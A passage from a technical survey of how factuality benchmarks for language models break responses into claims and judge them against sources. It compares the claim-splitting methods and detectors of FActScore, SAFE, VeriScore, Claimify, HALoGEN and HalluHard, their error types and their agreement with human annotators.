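| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |

Claimify has the best balance, but its designers also designed the test and used only one dataset. In hand checks, they disagreed with GPT-4o's entailment judgement on 5 of 80 claims, which suggests that the grading was fairly reliable.

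Wanner and colleagues use a single number instead. Their DecompScore is the average number of claims per response that the original sentence supports:

$$\text{DecompScore} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\{c \in D(y_i) : \text{the original sentence supports } c\}\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses and $D(y_i)$ is the list of claims from response $i$. Invented claims add nothing to the count, and omissions or overly large claims lower it. The weakness is that repetition raises the count. For instance, FActScore's prompt tends to return a series of claims that each repeat the last and add a detail, and all of them count. Wanner and colleagues therefore also recommend reading some of the claims.

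### Opinions treated as facts

Annotators found no factual claim in 37% of the sentences in the Copilot answers, but SAFE and DnD extracted claims from all but 6.5% and 2.7% of those sentences, respectively. If an answer calls a flag iconic and the encyclopaedia used to check it doesn't, the detector will probably mark the claim as unsupported and so count an opinion as a hallucination. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found that five were subjective, including a journalist's tribute to the actor Chadwick Boseman that PerplexityAI had repeated as fact.

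VeriScore is meant to extract only verifiable claims. It gives a language model a sentence with a little of the surrounding text, and the model returns either a list of self-contained claims or a statement that there is no verifiable claim. This keeps opinions out very effectively, but according to Metropolitansky and Larson it also misses 44% of the checkable elements. Some of those misses may be due to a difference in definitions, since they judge VeriScore by their own definition of what is checkable.

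Omissions distort the hallucination rate only if the omitted claims are more or less accurate than the rest. If VeriScore covers 56% of the checkable content, and 20% of the covered claims and 30% of the omitted ones are hallucinations, the true rate is

$$0.56 \times 20\% + 0.44 \times 30\% \approx 24\%$$

while the reported rate is 20%. We don't know which way the difference goes in practice. Vague statements are harder to extract but also harder to get wrong, so the omitted claims could well be the more accurate ones.

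In some fields, leaving out an important claim is worse than keeping unnecessary ones. In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) built a fact-checker for answers to veterinary questions and decided against filtering claims, because a filter might drop a claim that gives a wrong drug dose.

### One sentence divided three ways

Suppose that a model writes this about Ines Varholm, the invented botanist:

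> Ines Varholm was a brilliant Norwegian botanist who was born in Bergen in 1934, taught at the University of Oslo and studied the mosses of Svalbard.

The encyclopaedia entry gives 1931 as the year of birth and supports the claims about the university and the mosses, but it doesn't mention Svalbard or brilliance. Here are three ways to divide the 26 words into claims, with the unsupported ones in italics.

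| Division | Claims | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | *was a brilliant Norwegian botanist born in Bergen in 1934*; taught at the University of Oslo; *studied the mosses of Svalbard* | 2/3 = 67% |
| Single facts, checkable ones only | was Norwegian; was a botanist; was born in Bergen; *was born in 1934*; taught at the University of Oslo; *studied the mosses of Svalbard* | 2/6 = 33% |
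| Very fine | was a person; was Norwegian; was a botanist; *was brilliant*; was born in Bergen; *was born in 1934*; taught; taught at a university; taught at the University of Oslo; studied plants; studied mosses; *studied the mosses of Svalbard* | 3/12 = 25% |

The detector makes no errors in any row. In the coarse division, one wrong digit makes everything in the same claim count as wrong. The very fine division adds claims that could hardly be false, so errors make up a smaller share of the total. If the middle row had kept "was brilliant", its rate would have been 3/7, or 43%.

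Differences this large seem to be rare across many responses. Wanner and colleagues used several decomposition methods to split 6,000 biographies into claims, then ran the same detector on each method's claims. Min and colleagues had generated the biographies, 500 from each of 12 models.

| Method | Claims per biography | Share of claims the original sentence supports | Average factual precision |
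|---|---|---|---|
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |
| WiCE's prompt | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
| Wanner and colleagues' prompt | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |
| Prompt with a grammatical parse | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |

Wanner and colleagues' own prompt follows Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, so each claim states one property of one thing or one relation between two things. It produced more than twice as many claims as the prompt from WiCE, an earlier dataset of claims from Wikipedia, but the average score was the same. The full 11-point range in scores comes mainly from PredPatt, whose claims are often garbled. Scores for the prompted language models are all within 2.3 points of each other.

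The order of the models is also stable. GPT-4 came first and ChatGPT second with every prompted method in the table, and the bottom four models kept the same order. With PredPatt, GPT-4 fell to third. So a benchmark that uses one reasonable prompt throughout can probably rank models, though its absolute percentages depend somewhat on that prompt. All of this evidence comes from English biographies, which have a fairly regular style, so it might not carry over to essays or advice.

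### Lost context

A claim that is clear in its paragraph can change meaning when it stands alone. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a search might find that he opposes regulating AI or healthcare. The detector would then reject a claim that was true in the context of the podcast.

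Their test with $c$ and $c_{max}$ gives a rough estimate of how often this happens. With Google as the search engine, the added context changed the verdict for 12.5% of SAFE's claims. In 7.0% the short claim passed and the full version failed, and in 5.5% the reverse happened. These errors mostly cancel in the hallucination rate, which would change by about 1.5 points, but they still matter to anyone who wants to know which claims are false. The 12.5% probably overestimates the harm from missing context, because each version is searched separately and the results can differ by chance.

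Claimify, which puts much more effort into handling ambiguity, only reduced the share to 11.5%. When Metropolitansky and Larson removed the step that resolves ambiguous words, the results for context didn't change significantly, although entailment and coverage got worse. Such a step also misses some gaps in context. For example, "The unemployment rate decreased in California" contains no ambiguous word, but nobody can check it without knowing the period.

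The usual remedy is to give the decomposition engine more text. Kartáč and colleagues provide all of the answer's text since the last heading, so the language model can replace "it" or "this drug" with a name. Claimify puts inferred material in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so readers can see what the model added.

### Claims that are too coarse or too fine

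The best size for a claim may depend on the detector. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, define the atomicity of a claim as

$$\text{atomicity} = \log_2(\text{number of pieces of information})$$

so a claim with one fact has atomicity 0, and a claim with four has atomicity 2. They made larger claims by merging FActScore's atomic facts in pairs, and smaller ones by splitting them further. At atomicity −1, "The String is a collection of poetry" turns into fragments such as "String exists".

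They then measured how confident several detectors were at each claim size. A detector built on Llama 3 8B, with retrieved passages as evidence, was most confident about single facts. A smaller model trained on FActScore's data was most confident about claims with four facts. If this is right, no single prompt for splitting responses into claims suits every detector.

Confidence is the gap between the probabilities that a detector gives to "true" and "false", and a detector can be confidently wrong. Confidence and accuracy were closely correlated across the tests (0.88), but when Lu and colleagues trained a system to choose the claim size that maximised confidence, accuracy did not always improve. It improved on claims from PerplexityAI. On ChatGPT claims with four facts, the detector's confidence was slightly higher than with FActScore's prompt (0.64 against 0.62), but its accuracy was much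 lower (65% against 84%). Lu and colleagues suspect that the ChatGPT claims were too hard for the detector.

A weak decomposition model can also produce far too many claims. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) split Lu and colleagues' merged claims using FActScore's prompt and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, much smaller than the model Min and colleagues used. This produced about 11 claims from each merged claim that should contain two facts, while VeriScore's prompt on the same model produced between two and three. The extra claims can only be repetitions, trivial claims or inventions.

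The surplus seems to do some harm. Over six tests, macro-F1 was 65.5 with FActScore's prompt and 69.8 with VeriScore's. (Macro-F1 measures how well a system identifies both true and false texts, and 100 is perfect.) FActScore's prompt had the higher macro-F1 on long Copilot answers, but accuracy averaged over the true and false answers was close to 50% for both prompts, which is no better than guessing.

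### Omitted, invented and corrected claims

Wanner and colleagues illustrate omissions and inventions with the made-up sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher, so two of the sentence's four claims are false. If an engine extracts only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician", the hallucination rate comes out as 0% instead of 50%. If the engine adds that Babbage was an engineer and a dancer, the detector will mark the first claim true and the second false, even though the model made neither claim.

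To remove invented claims, Wanner and colleagues recommend checking each claim against the sentence it came from and deleting those that don't follow. With their own prompt, this deleted about 1.2 of every 43.5 claims. The effect on scores was surprisingly large for some models. With FActScore's prompt, ChatGPT's score rose from 52.2% to 59.9%, while InstructGPT's rose only from 43.6% to 44.0%.

Refusals probably explain the difference. Wanner and colleagues left replies such as "I'm sorry, I don't have any information" in the data, and the engine turned them into claims that no encyclopaedia could support. In Min and colleagues' hand-checked sample, ChatGPT declined about one prompt in seven and InstructGPT declined almost none. A benchmark should therefore remove refusals before decomposition, as Min and colleagues did.

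Deleting claims doesn't help with omissions, because a missing claim isn't there to check. It also only partly repairs a subtler fault, in which the language model corrects an error while rewriting the sentence. Suppose the response says that Varholm was born in 1934, but the model writes "was born in 1931", which is the true year. With the six-claim division above, the hallucination rate falls from 2/6 to 1/6. If a filter then detects that the claim doesn't match the sentence and deletes it, the rate is 1/5, or 20%, which is still well below the correct 33%.

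Published entailment rates count silent corrections together with every other unfaithful claim, so it isn't clear how often they occur. They seem most likely for famous subjects, because the engine has a lot of information about them. Metropolitansky and Larson have a related worry about Molecular Facts, a method that uses a language model's own knowledge to identify the person a name refers to. Claimify expands an abbreviation only if the question or the surrounding text gives the full form.

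### True claims that add up to a false account

A response can be wrong even when every claim extracted from it is true, because the error lies in how the claims relate. For example, a response might say that a factory closed in 2019 because inspectors had found asbestos. The factory did close in 2019, but inspectors found the asbestos a year later, when they surveyed the empty building. If an engine extracts only "The factory closed in 2019" and "Inspectors found asbestos in the factory", the response gets a perfect score.

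Magomere and colleagues try to prevent this by having the language model list the relations in a sentence, such as cause, time order, comparison and negation, before it extracts any claims. The model must then preserve those relations, which makes some claims larger and conflicts with the aim of keeping them as small as possible. The method also processes one sentence at a time, with two sentences of context on either side, so it may miss a misleading account that extends over several paragraphs.

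Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, describe systems that accept a claim because one document confirms the person, another the place and a third the date, although no single event had all three. They use a separate label, "undercutter", for a passage that seems to support a claim until the reader sees an omitted condition or objection.

### Does decomposition help?

Researchers disagree about whether dividing a response into claims makes fact-checking more accurate. One point in its favour is that modern language models rarely misstate the text they divide. About 1% of the claims from Claimify and VeriScore did not follow from the source, nor did 2% to 6% of the claims from the prompted methods that Wanner and colleagues tested.

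Smaller units also seem to help in finding errors. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) looked for hallucinations without using a knowledge source. They sampled several responses to the same prompt and measured whether each sentence or claim in one response agreed with the other responses. Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences.

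Kartáč and colleagues report high correlations between their system and veterinary experts. The experts received claims that a language model had already extracted, so the correlations measure agreement only on the steps after extraction.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. They collected 399 complex rumours from Twitter, divided them into 1,169 smaller claims, and had annotators mark the passages in news articles that settled each one. A language model then judged whether each whole rumour was true or false. In some conditions it saw all the evidence again after every small claim, and in others it saw only the matching passage. It also received either the annotators' verdicts on the small claims, its own earlier verdicts, or none.

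| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole rumour with all evidence, no decomposition | 0.564 |
| All evidence repeated, annotators' verdicts | 0.587 |
| All evidence repeated, predicted verdicts | 0.434 |
| All evidence repeated, no verdicts | 0.581 |
| Matched passages, annotators' verdicts | 0.627 |
| Matched passages, predicted verdicts | 0.596 |
| Matched passages, no verdicts | 0.549 |

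Akhter and colleagues conclude that decomposition helps only if each small claim has its own evidence and the verdicts on those claims are reliable. Matched passages without verdicts did slightly worse than no decomposition. The best result used the annotators' verdicts, which no automatic system has. With predicted verdicts, and evidence still matched by hand, the score was 0.03 higher than with no decomposition, but it varied by about as much between runs, so the gain could be chance. On two other datasets, dividing the claims and repeating the same evidence for each part lowered macro-F1, from 0.755 to 0.688 on one and by an insignificant amount on the other.

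Dey and Collomosse found larger losses with a more rigid method, which splits each claim into slots for who, what, when, where, why and how. On FEVER, a set of short claims about Wikipedia, this cut one model's accuracy from 88.7% to 61.1%. Adding a second check, which compared the extracted evidence with the full claim, raised accuracy to 78.7%. Across all the cases where the slots had lowered accuracy, the second check recovered about half of the loss. Dey and Collomosse attribute the losses to the slots rather than to decomposition in general. This seems right, since there is little to gain from dividing a claim of a few words into six parts.

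These results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The entailment rates measure how often the claims are faithful to the response. Akhter and colleagues, like Dey and Collomosse, measure whether a system reaches the right verdict on a whole statement, and one misjudged claim can make that verdict wrong. Suppose that a detector accepts 95% of true claims, with independent errors, and that a statement counts as true only if all of its claims pass. A true statement with ten claims then passes with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. A benchmark that reports the share of supported claims would still give the same statement 95% on average. Such a benchmark also has to divide the response into claims in some way to compute that share.

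The strength of the detector probably matters as well. Lu and colleagues cite work by Hu and colleagues in which decomposition helped weak detectors more than strong ones. A weak detector may make mistakes when it checks a sentence with four facts, whereas a strong one can check the sentence whole, so dividing it has only disadvantages. If so, the case for very small claims has weakened since Min and colleagues chose them in 2023.

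It is less clear how the point about matched evidence applies to factuality benchmarks. FActScore and SAFE search separately for evidence on each claim, which resembles the matched condition, though a search is less reliable than an annotator. HALoGEN's summarisation task instead gives the detector the whole article with every claim, which is closer to the repeated condition. News articles are short and the detector judges one claim at a time, so the harm may be small. A direct test would check the same summary claims twice, once against the full article and once against only the passages relevant to each claim, and compare both sets of verdicts with human labels.

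## How does an automatic detector decide whether a claim is supported?

After the decomposition engine lists the claims, the detector compares each one with a source and returns a verdict. The simplest detectors look up a name in an index, while the most elaborate ones search the web and open the documents a response cites. A detector can flag a supported claim (a false alarm), which makes the tested model look worse than it is, or pass an unsupported one (a miss), which makes the model look better. Detectors differ in what counts as "not supported" and in which of these errors they tend to make.

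### Looking up a name

HALoGEN's code task uses the simplest kind of detector. Ravichander and colleagues look up each imported name in PyPI, then in the list of Python's standard library modules. If neither lists the name, the import counts as a hallucination. They consider this exact search more accurate than their detectors for open-ended text. But they manually checked only the detectors that use a language model, so the code detector has no published accuracy figure.

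The lookup still produces false alarms because the name a program imports can differ from the package's name on PyPI, as with OpenCV's `cv2`. HALoGEN lists `win32com` and `rest_framework` as examples of hallucinated packages, but both are real. The package pywin32 provides `win32com`, which lets Python programs control Windows applications such as Excel, and djangorestframework provides `rest_framework`, a popular toolkit for building web services.

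The lookup flagged 82 of GPT-4's 1,348 imports, and Ravichander and colleagues print five of the flagged names: `googlesearch`, `geometry_msgs`, `old_module`, `win32com` and `moveit_msgs`. Four of the five exist. `googlesearch` comes with a package called googlesearch-python, and the two names ending in `_msgs` belong to the Robot Operating System, which distributes software through its own channels. `old_module` looks like a placeholder for one of the user's own files. The five names may not be typical, since they come from an analysis of flagged names that also occur in training data, where real software is more likely to appear. But GPT-4's hallucination rate on this task was only 4%, so even a few common false alarms could account for much of it.

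Ravichander and colleagues noticed the problem when they traced the flagged names back to training data. Some had a different name in the index, and others were deprecated packages, files from someone's own project, or classes inside another package. The false alarms also affect their account of why models hallucinate. Of the 29 distinct names that the lookup flagged for Llama-3 70B, 21 appeared in a large collection of web text. They interpret this as a sign that the model learned incorrect facts from its training data. But one of the examples for this model is `pythoncom`, which is another part of pywin32. For modules like this, the error was in the lookup rather than the training data.

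Lookup can also miss hallucinations, because anyone can register an unused name on PyPI. If a model invents a package name in 2024 and somebody registers it in 2025, the same response fails the check before the registration and passes afterward. This case is also the most dangerous for users, because an attacker can register a name that models often invent and fill the package with malicious code. Ravichander and colleagues give this security risk as one reason for testing code, but their detector would count the attacker's package as a correct answer.

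HALoGEN checks scientific references by looking up their titles in Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers, so "not supported" means that the index has no matching title. Many real documents fail this test. When asked for references to support the claim that lawyers can lie for their clients, Mistral 7B listed several court cases. One was *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), a famous US Supreme Court decision about the right to a competent lawyer. Another was *Berger v. United States*, which the model dated to 1961 and attributed to an appeals court, although the famous case of that name is a Supreme Court decision from 1935. Because the index does not cover court decisions, the lookup cannot separate the sound citation from the doubtful one. The lookup can also accept false references to academic papers, because it checks only the title and would pass a real title with invented authors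 and an invented journal.

### Computing the answer

HALoGEN builds its yes/no and counting questions so that the correct answer is known in advance, and a program compares the response with it. For example, Llama-2 7B replied that 8,089 is not prime and gave its factorisation as 2³ × 3² × 13. Because 8,089 is prime, the program flags the "no" and every factor as unsupported. In the flight questions, a response that says "yes" and gives a route with two real legs and one invented leg contains two supported claims (the real legs) and two unsupported claims (the invented leg and the "yes").

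Here "not supported" means "differs from the known answer", and the comparison is reliable. Errors come from the rules about what to flag. The program flags any factor that a response gives for a prime, so a model that correctly answered "Yes, its only factors are 1 and 8,089" could be marked as hallucinating twice. It also flags every senator's name, so a response that correctly said "no" and then named a senator who attended a different college would be penalized for a true statement. The prompts ask for factors only after a "no" and for a senator only after a "yes", so these false alarms would mainly affect models that add extra information.

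The counting tasks and the impossible lists check answers against ready-made lists, which can be disputed or out of date. Schools in much of Latin America teach that America is one continent, but a program whose list has separate entries for North and South America would reject that answer. A program using a list of countries from before 2018 would reject Eswatini, which was called Swaziland until that year. RedPajama 7B misspelled two continents as "Afrika" and "Antartica" in one answer, and whether these count as hallucinations depends on how strictly the program compares strings.

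### Reading a supplied text

For summaries and simplified texts, HALoGEN prompts a language model to judge whether a claim is correct given the passage, and counts the claim as not supported if the model outputs "no".

Judging entailment is hard because readers bring background knowledge to a text. One of HALoGEN's articles reports that Bob Barker, who hosted *The Price Is Right* for 35 years, returned to the show for its April 1 edition. RedPajama 3B's summary says that Barker came back for the April Fool's Day episode and calls him the show's original host. The article never mentions April Fool's Day, but most readers would accept the claim because they know it falls on April 1. The article also doesn't call Barker the original host, and the claim is false because Bill Cullen hosted an earlier version in the 1950s. A detector may pass both claims if it accepts plausible inferences, or flag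 both if it requires explicit wording. When Ravichander and colleagues studied the causes of errors in summaries, they discarded claims for which entailment was ambiguous, but the benchmark must label every claim.

A yes/no answer also hides whether the passage contradicts the claim or merely omits it. Many entailment models instead give probabilities for three outcomes: entailment, contradiction and neutral. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, use such a model in a detector called HallDetect. They divide the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which gives up to 31 overlapping views of the text, because the evidence may be in one sentence or spread over several paragraphs. The model compares the claim $c$ with every piece $k$, and the score is

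$$\text{Score}(c) = \max_k P(\text{entailment} \mid k, c) - \max_k P(\text{contradiction} \mid k, c)$$

The two maxima can come from different pieces. With made-up probabilities, three of the claims about Ines Varholm might score as follows.

| Claim | Highest entailment | Highest contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varholm taught at the University of Oslo | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Varholm was born in 1934 | 0.03 | 0.96 | −0.93 |
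| Varholm won the Brandt Medal | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The wrong birth year gets a strongly negative score, while the medal, which the entry doesn't mention, scores close to zero.

This method probably leans towards false alarms. One piece that seems to contradict a claim can outweigh good support elsewhere, and small pieces lack context. If the entry said "She was born in Tromsø" about one of Varholm's colleagues, that sentence, read on its own, would appear to contradict Varholm's birth in Bergen. Oukelmoun and colleagues accept this tendency because they designed HallDetect for audits, where a miss is worse than a false alarm.

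HallDetect's entailment model has 435 million parameters, roughly a twentieth the size of the language models that extract the claims. Oukelmoun and colleagues tested HallDetect on news summaries, dialogue summaries, deliberately altered summaries and biomedical questions. On three of the four, it did better than other methods that use a similar amount of computation. They do not claim that it beats larger detectors, and they have not yet compared it with MiniCheck, the small fact-checker most like it. The tests graded whole responses, so they don't measure how often the verdicts on single claims are right.

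### Searching first, then judging

In an open-domain task, the detector must find evidence before judging a claim. In FActScore, Min and colleagues retrieve five passages from the Wikipedia page of the person the claim is about, of up to 256 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). A language model receives the passages and the claim, followed by "True or False?", and the detector takes the more probable answer. "Not supported" therefore means that the model did not answer "True" when given these five passages.

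Turning each claim into a question and comparing the answers worked worse because the questions were often vague. For the claim that Samuel Oboh is an architect, the generated question was "What is Samuel Oboh's job?" The answer was "Vice President", which is also correct but doesn't match "architect", so the detector flagged a true claim.

A language model may rely on its own assumptions even when it has the right passages. For example, the detector accepted a biography's claim that Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although a Wikipedia passage calls him a Canadian architect. Min and colleagues therefore added a second check that hides each word of the claim in turn and measures how likely that word is given the reference text. In the combined version, a claim counts as supported only if it passes both checks.

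The table shows the factual precision of three systems, as scored by several versions of the detector and by human annotators. The Llama model has 7 billion parameters and was trained to follow instructions.

| Detector | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Coin toss | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| ChatGPT without passages | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
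| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| Llama with passages | 56.6% | 75.4% | 71.6% |
| Llama with passages and word check | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

The error of less than 2% that Min and colleagues report for their estimator holds only if the best version is chosen for each system. The version using Llama with the word check is within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but almost 10 points too low for PerplexityAI. The version using ChatGPT with passages is accurate for PerplexityAI but 5 to 7 points too high for the other two. Somebody testing a new model doesn't know which version will suit it, so Min and colleagues recommend running both. Rankings are more dependable than scores. Both versions put the three systems in the right order, and their scores for a larger group of 12 models and human writers had a correlation of 0.99.

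The table also shows that a score can be nearly right even when many of the verdicts are wrong. A coin toss comes within 8 points of the human score for InstructGPT, closer than Llama with passages does. To evaluate single verdicts, Min and colleagues used F1, which combines the share of unsupported claims that the detector flags with the share of flagged claims that are unsupported. On ChatGPT's biographies, F1 was 80 for ChatGPT with passages and 71 for Llama with the word check. So ChatGPT judged single claims better, but its overall score was further off because most of its errors were misses, whereas Llama's false alarms and misses largely cancelled out.

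Finding the evidence seems to be the main difficulty. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts that ChatGPT gave when it was supplied with retrieved passages. In 21 of them, no passage directly supported or contradicted the claim, and in another five, an irrelevant passage had misled the model. ChatGPT had the right passage in only one case. Claims about absence are especially difficult, because checking that an actor did not appear in a film can mean reading the whole page.

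Biographies are also a fairly easy case. In a small trial with ten prompts about research papers, the estimated precision was 73.6%, more than 7 points above the human score of 66.2%.

SAFE, LongFact's detector, searches Google instead of Wikipedia. For each claim, a language model writes five search queries in turn, using the earlier results to write the next query. It then decides whether the combined results support the claim. SAFE can use far more sources than FActScore, but Fan and colleagues point out that the search service returns only a short snippet of each page.

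A snippet is usually enough to check a fact that an encyclopaedia states in one sentence, but often not a detail in a table, a footnote or the middle of a paper. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a response cited a review article for the claim that some leptoquarks, which are hypothetical particles, could contribute to a rare particle decay. SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets showed only that the article was a general review, but the article does discuss this effect. A detector can also accept an unsupported claim if an ambiguous snippet seems to confirm it but the full page does not.

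### Opening the cited document

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard's judge to read more than snippets. Outside the coding questions, their prompts tell the tested model to cite a source for each factual claim, so the judge has a specific document to look for. It works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts claims that come with a citation. It skips statements without one.
2. For each claim, it searches Google up to five times, with five results per search, and stops as soon as it has enough evidence.
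3. After each search, the program can download up to two web pages and one PDF. It then divides the text into blocks and keeps the most relevant ones, about 1,500 words in total.
4. A language model decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim.

If either check in the last step fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. If the judge can't decide, another language model runs its own web search.

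Checking references and content separately catches errors that looking up titles would miss. One response cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper is real, but SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time. Such errors are common. On research questions, 6% of references from GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search failed the reference check, while 52% of its claims failed the content check.

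Although the judge downloads the full text of each document, it bases its verdict on about 1,500 words, a small part of a long paper. If the program picks the wrong blocks of text, the judge could raise the same false alarm as SAFE. Technical failures can also make the detector miss hallucinations. If a website prevents the download, the claim isn't counted as a hallucination, even if it was invented.

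The judge can also err by being too strict. Its instructions require every detail of a citation to match, so it rejected a citation that gave a paper's pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645, which the human annotators accepted. A claim that its source only partly supports also counts as unsupported. One response cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for advice on helping pupils who struggle, and added sample questions for a physics class. The judge flagged the claim because the questions were not in the book, while the human annotators considered them a fair application of its ideas.

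The automatic judge can also be too lenient. It accepted a response's general rule about puns in a trademark case over the name "Fish-Fri", but a human annotator found that the court had never stated such a rule. HalluHard's "not supported" label covers faults ranging from invented papers to a page number that is off by one.

For code, Fan and colleagues use a separate judge that reads the whole response, because a function that looks invented may be defined a few lines earlier. This also helps with placeholders such as `my_class` and `your_module`. HALoGEN's lookup flagged these names, but a judge that sees the surrounding text is much more likely to recognise that they stand for the user's own files.

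### Missing and outdated evidence

A detector needs a rule for when it finds no evidence for or against a claim. HALoGEN and FActScore count such claims as hallucinations, while FactBench labels them undecidable and gives them half weight. Which rule is better depends on how complete the source is. Wikipedia is fairly complete for biographies, although Min and colleagues found a few true claims that it omits, such as one about a memoir by Hibo Wardere.

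The detector can also miss evidence by searching the wrong part of a good source. FActScore's retrieval step searches only the page about the person. Wikipedia's article on the newspaper *Românul* says that Zamfir Arbore worked there, but Arbore's own page does not. A human annotator who could consult other pages missed this evidence, and the automatic detector cannot find it.

Evidence also goes out of date. FActScore uses a copy of Wikipedia from 1 April 2023, so it would reject a newer model's correct claim that the tennis player Rafael Nadal retired in November 2024. As a fixed copy ages, detectors wrongly reject more correct claims about things that change, especially claims from the newest models. Live sources such as Google or PyPI avoid this, but the same response can then get different verdicts in different months, which makes scores harder to compare. The most careful approach is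 probably to fix the source on a stated date and ask only about facts that were settled by then.

### Judges related to the models they test

A language model used as a detector may favour its own output or that of a closely related model. It may have learned the same falsehoods from similar training data, or it may be more likely to accept claims in familiar wording. Oukelmoun and colleagues mention this self-preference as one reason for using a separate entailment model.

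In FActScore, ChatGPT judged the claims in its own biographies without any passages and put their factual precision at 90%, compared with 58% from human annotators. It also overestimated the precision of InstructGPT, another OpenAI model, by 40 points, but that of PerplexityAI, which draws on web searches, by only 3. With Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT overestimated its own precision by 7 points. Llama overestimated ChatGPT's precision by 17 points with the same passages, so there is no clear sign that ChatGPT still favoured its own output once it had evidence. A judge related to the model it evaluates therefore seems much less worrying when it has a text to read than when it relies on memory.

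HALoGEN's summarisation task does give the judge a text to check claims against, but it is unclear whether that judge is GPT-3.5 or Llama-3.1-70B. Ravichander and colleagues name one in their main text and the other in their appendix. Of the 14 models ranked, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B tied for the lowest hallucination rate on this task, at 2%, so either the judge or a close relative of it tied for first.

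This could be a coincidence. Both were among the stronger models in the group, and GPT-4 was only one point behind. There is no such ambiguity on historical events, where Llama-2 70B judged whether each response confirmed the impossible meeting and was also one of the models tested. It had a nearly perfect record there. But the judge only has to decide what the response says, so false beliefs about history should matter less.

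HalluHard has the same overlap between judge and tested models, since its judge is GPT-5-mini with reasoning and one of the models it tests is GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning. A second judge from another company could grade the same claims to check for bias. If each judge ranks models from its own company higher than the other judge does, the benchmark has a bias that a larger sample won't fix.

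### Agreement with human annotators

Researchers usually validate a detector by comparing its verdicts with those of people. The table collects the main results.

| Detector | Claims checked | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALoGEN's entailment judge | summaries | 100 claims | 91% agreement |
| HALoGEN's entailment judge | simplified texts | 100 claims | 92% agreement |
| HALoGEN's meeting judge | historical events | 100 responses | 83% agreement |
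| FActScore's estimator, best version for each system | biographies | 183 prompts for each of three systems | overall score within 2 points of the human score |
| SAFE | biographies | about 16,000 claims | 72% agreement |
| SAFE | disagreements from the row above | 100 claims | SAFE right in 76% |
| HalluHard's judge | research questions | about 120 claims | 97.0% agreement on references, 87.9% on content |
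| SAFE | same research questions | about 120 claims | 94.0% on references, 81.8% on content |
| OpenAI model with web search | same research questions | about 120 claims | 98.0% on references, 84.9% on content |
| Two human annotators with each other | same research questions | about 120 claims | 93.5% on references, 92.5% on content |
| HalluHard's judge | legal cases | 100 claims | 94% on references, 86% on content |

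These percentages are not directly comparable. HALoGEN's 91% on summaries may be a less impressive result than its 83% on historical events. Across all 14 models, the detector flagged about 9% of the claims in summaries. If the 100 claims were a random sample and that share is roughly right, a detector that always answered "supported" would also have agreed with people about 91% of the time. For historical events, the judge found a confirmed meeting in a little over a third of the responses, so a constant answer would have been right less than two thirds of the time. The samples are also small, with 100 items each, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 95% for summaries and from about 74% to 89% for historical events.

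SAFE's 72% looks poor, but the human labels came from FActScore's annotators, who had to rely on Wikipedia, whereas SAFE could search the whole web. Some of the disagreements are therefore differences between the sources. Wei, Yang and colleagues rechecked 100 disagreements and found SAFE right in 76. If SAFE was also right whenever it agreed with the annotators, its accuracy would be

$$0.72 + 0.28 \times 0.76 \approx 93\%$$

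This is an upper estimate, because SAFE and the annotators could both be wrong about the same claim.

The research questions in HalluHard offer the fairest comparison because three automatic judges were tested on the same claims against the same human labels. HalluHard's judge agreed with the human labels on content more often than SAFE did, but the 6-point gap is only about seven claims. Of the cases that only HalluHard's judge got right, Fan and colleagues attribute half to SAFE's lack of evidence and the rest to differences in strictness. Their judge cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model with web search. The two human annotators needed about 10 hours for the same ten responses, mostly because they had to understand the papers first.

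On references, the automatic judges agreed with the human consensus more often than the two annotators agreed with each other. This doesn't mean that the judges are better than people in general, because a single annotator sometimes forgets to check a detail such as the year, and the consensus removes many of those slips. On content, the annotators agreed with each other more often than any judge agreed with them, although they differed on about one claim in thirteen, usually over whether a paraphrase was close enough to the source.

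The legal test is weaker evidence because the annotator saw each of the judge's decisions and said whether it was right. People tend to agree with a verdict they have already seen, so 86% may be too high. Neither test covered HalluHard's medical or coding questions.

The agreement rates in the table don't separate false alarms from misses. Doing so requires both sensitivity, the share of unsupported claims that the detector flags, and specificity, the share of supported claims that it passes. On a set of mostly supported claims, a detector that passed everything would agree with people most of the time, with a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity of zero.

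## How do verdicts on single claims become a score for a model?

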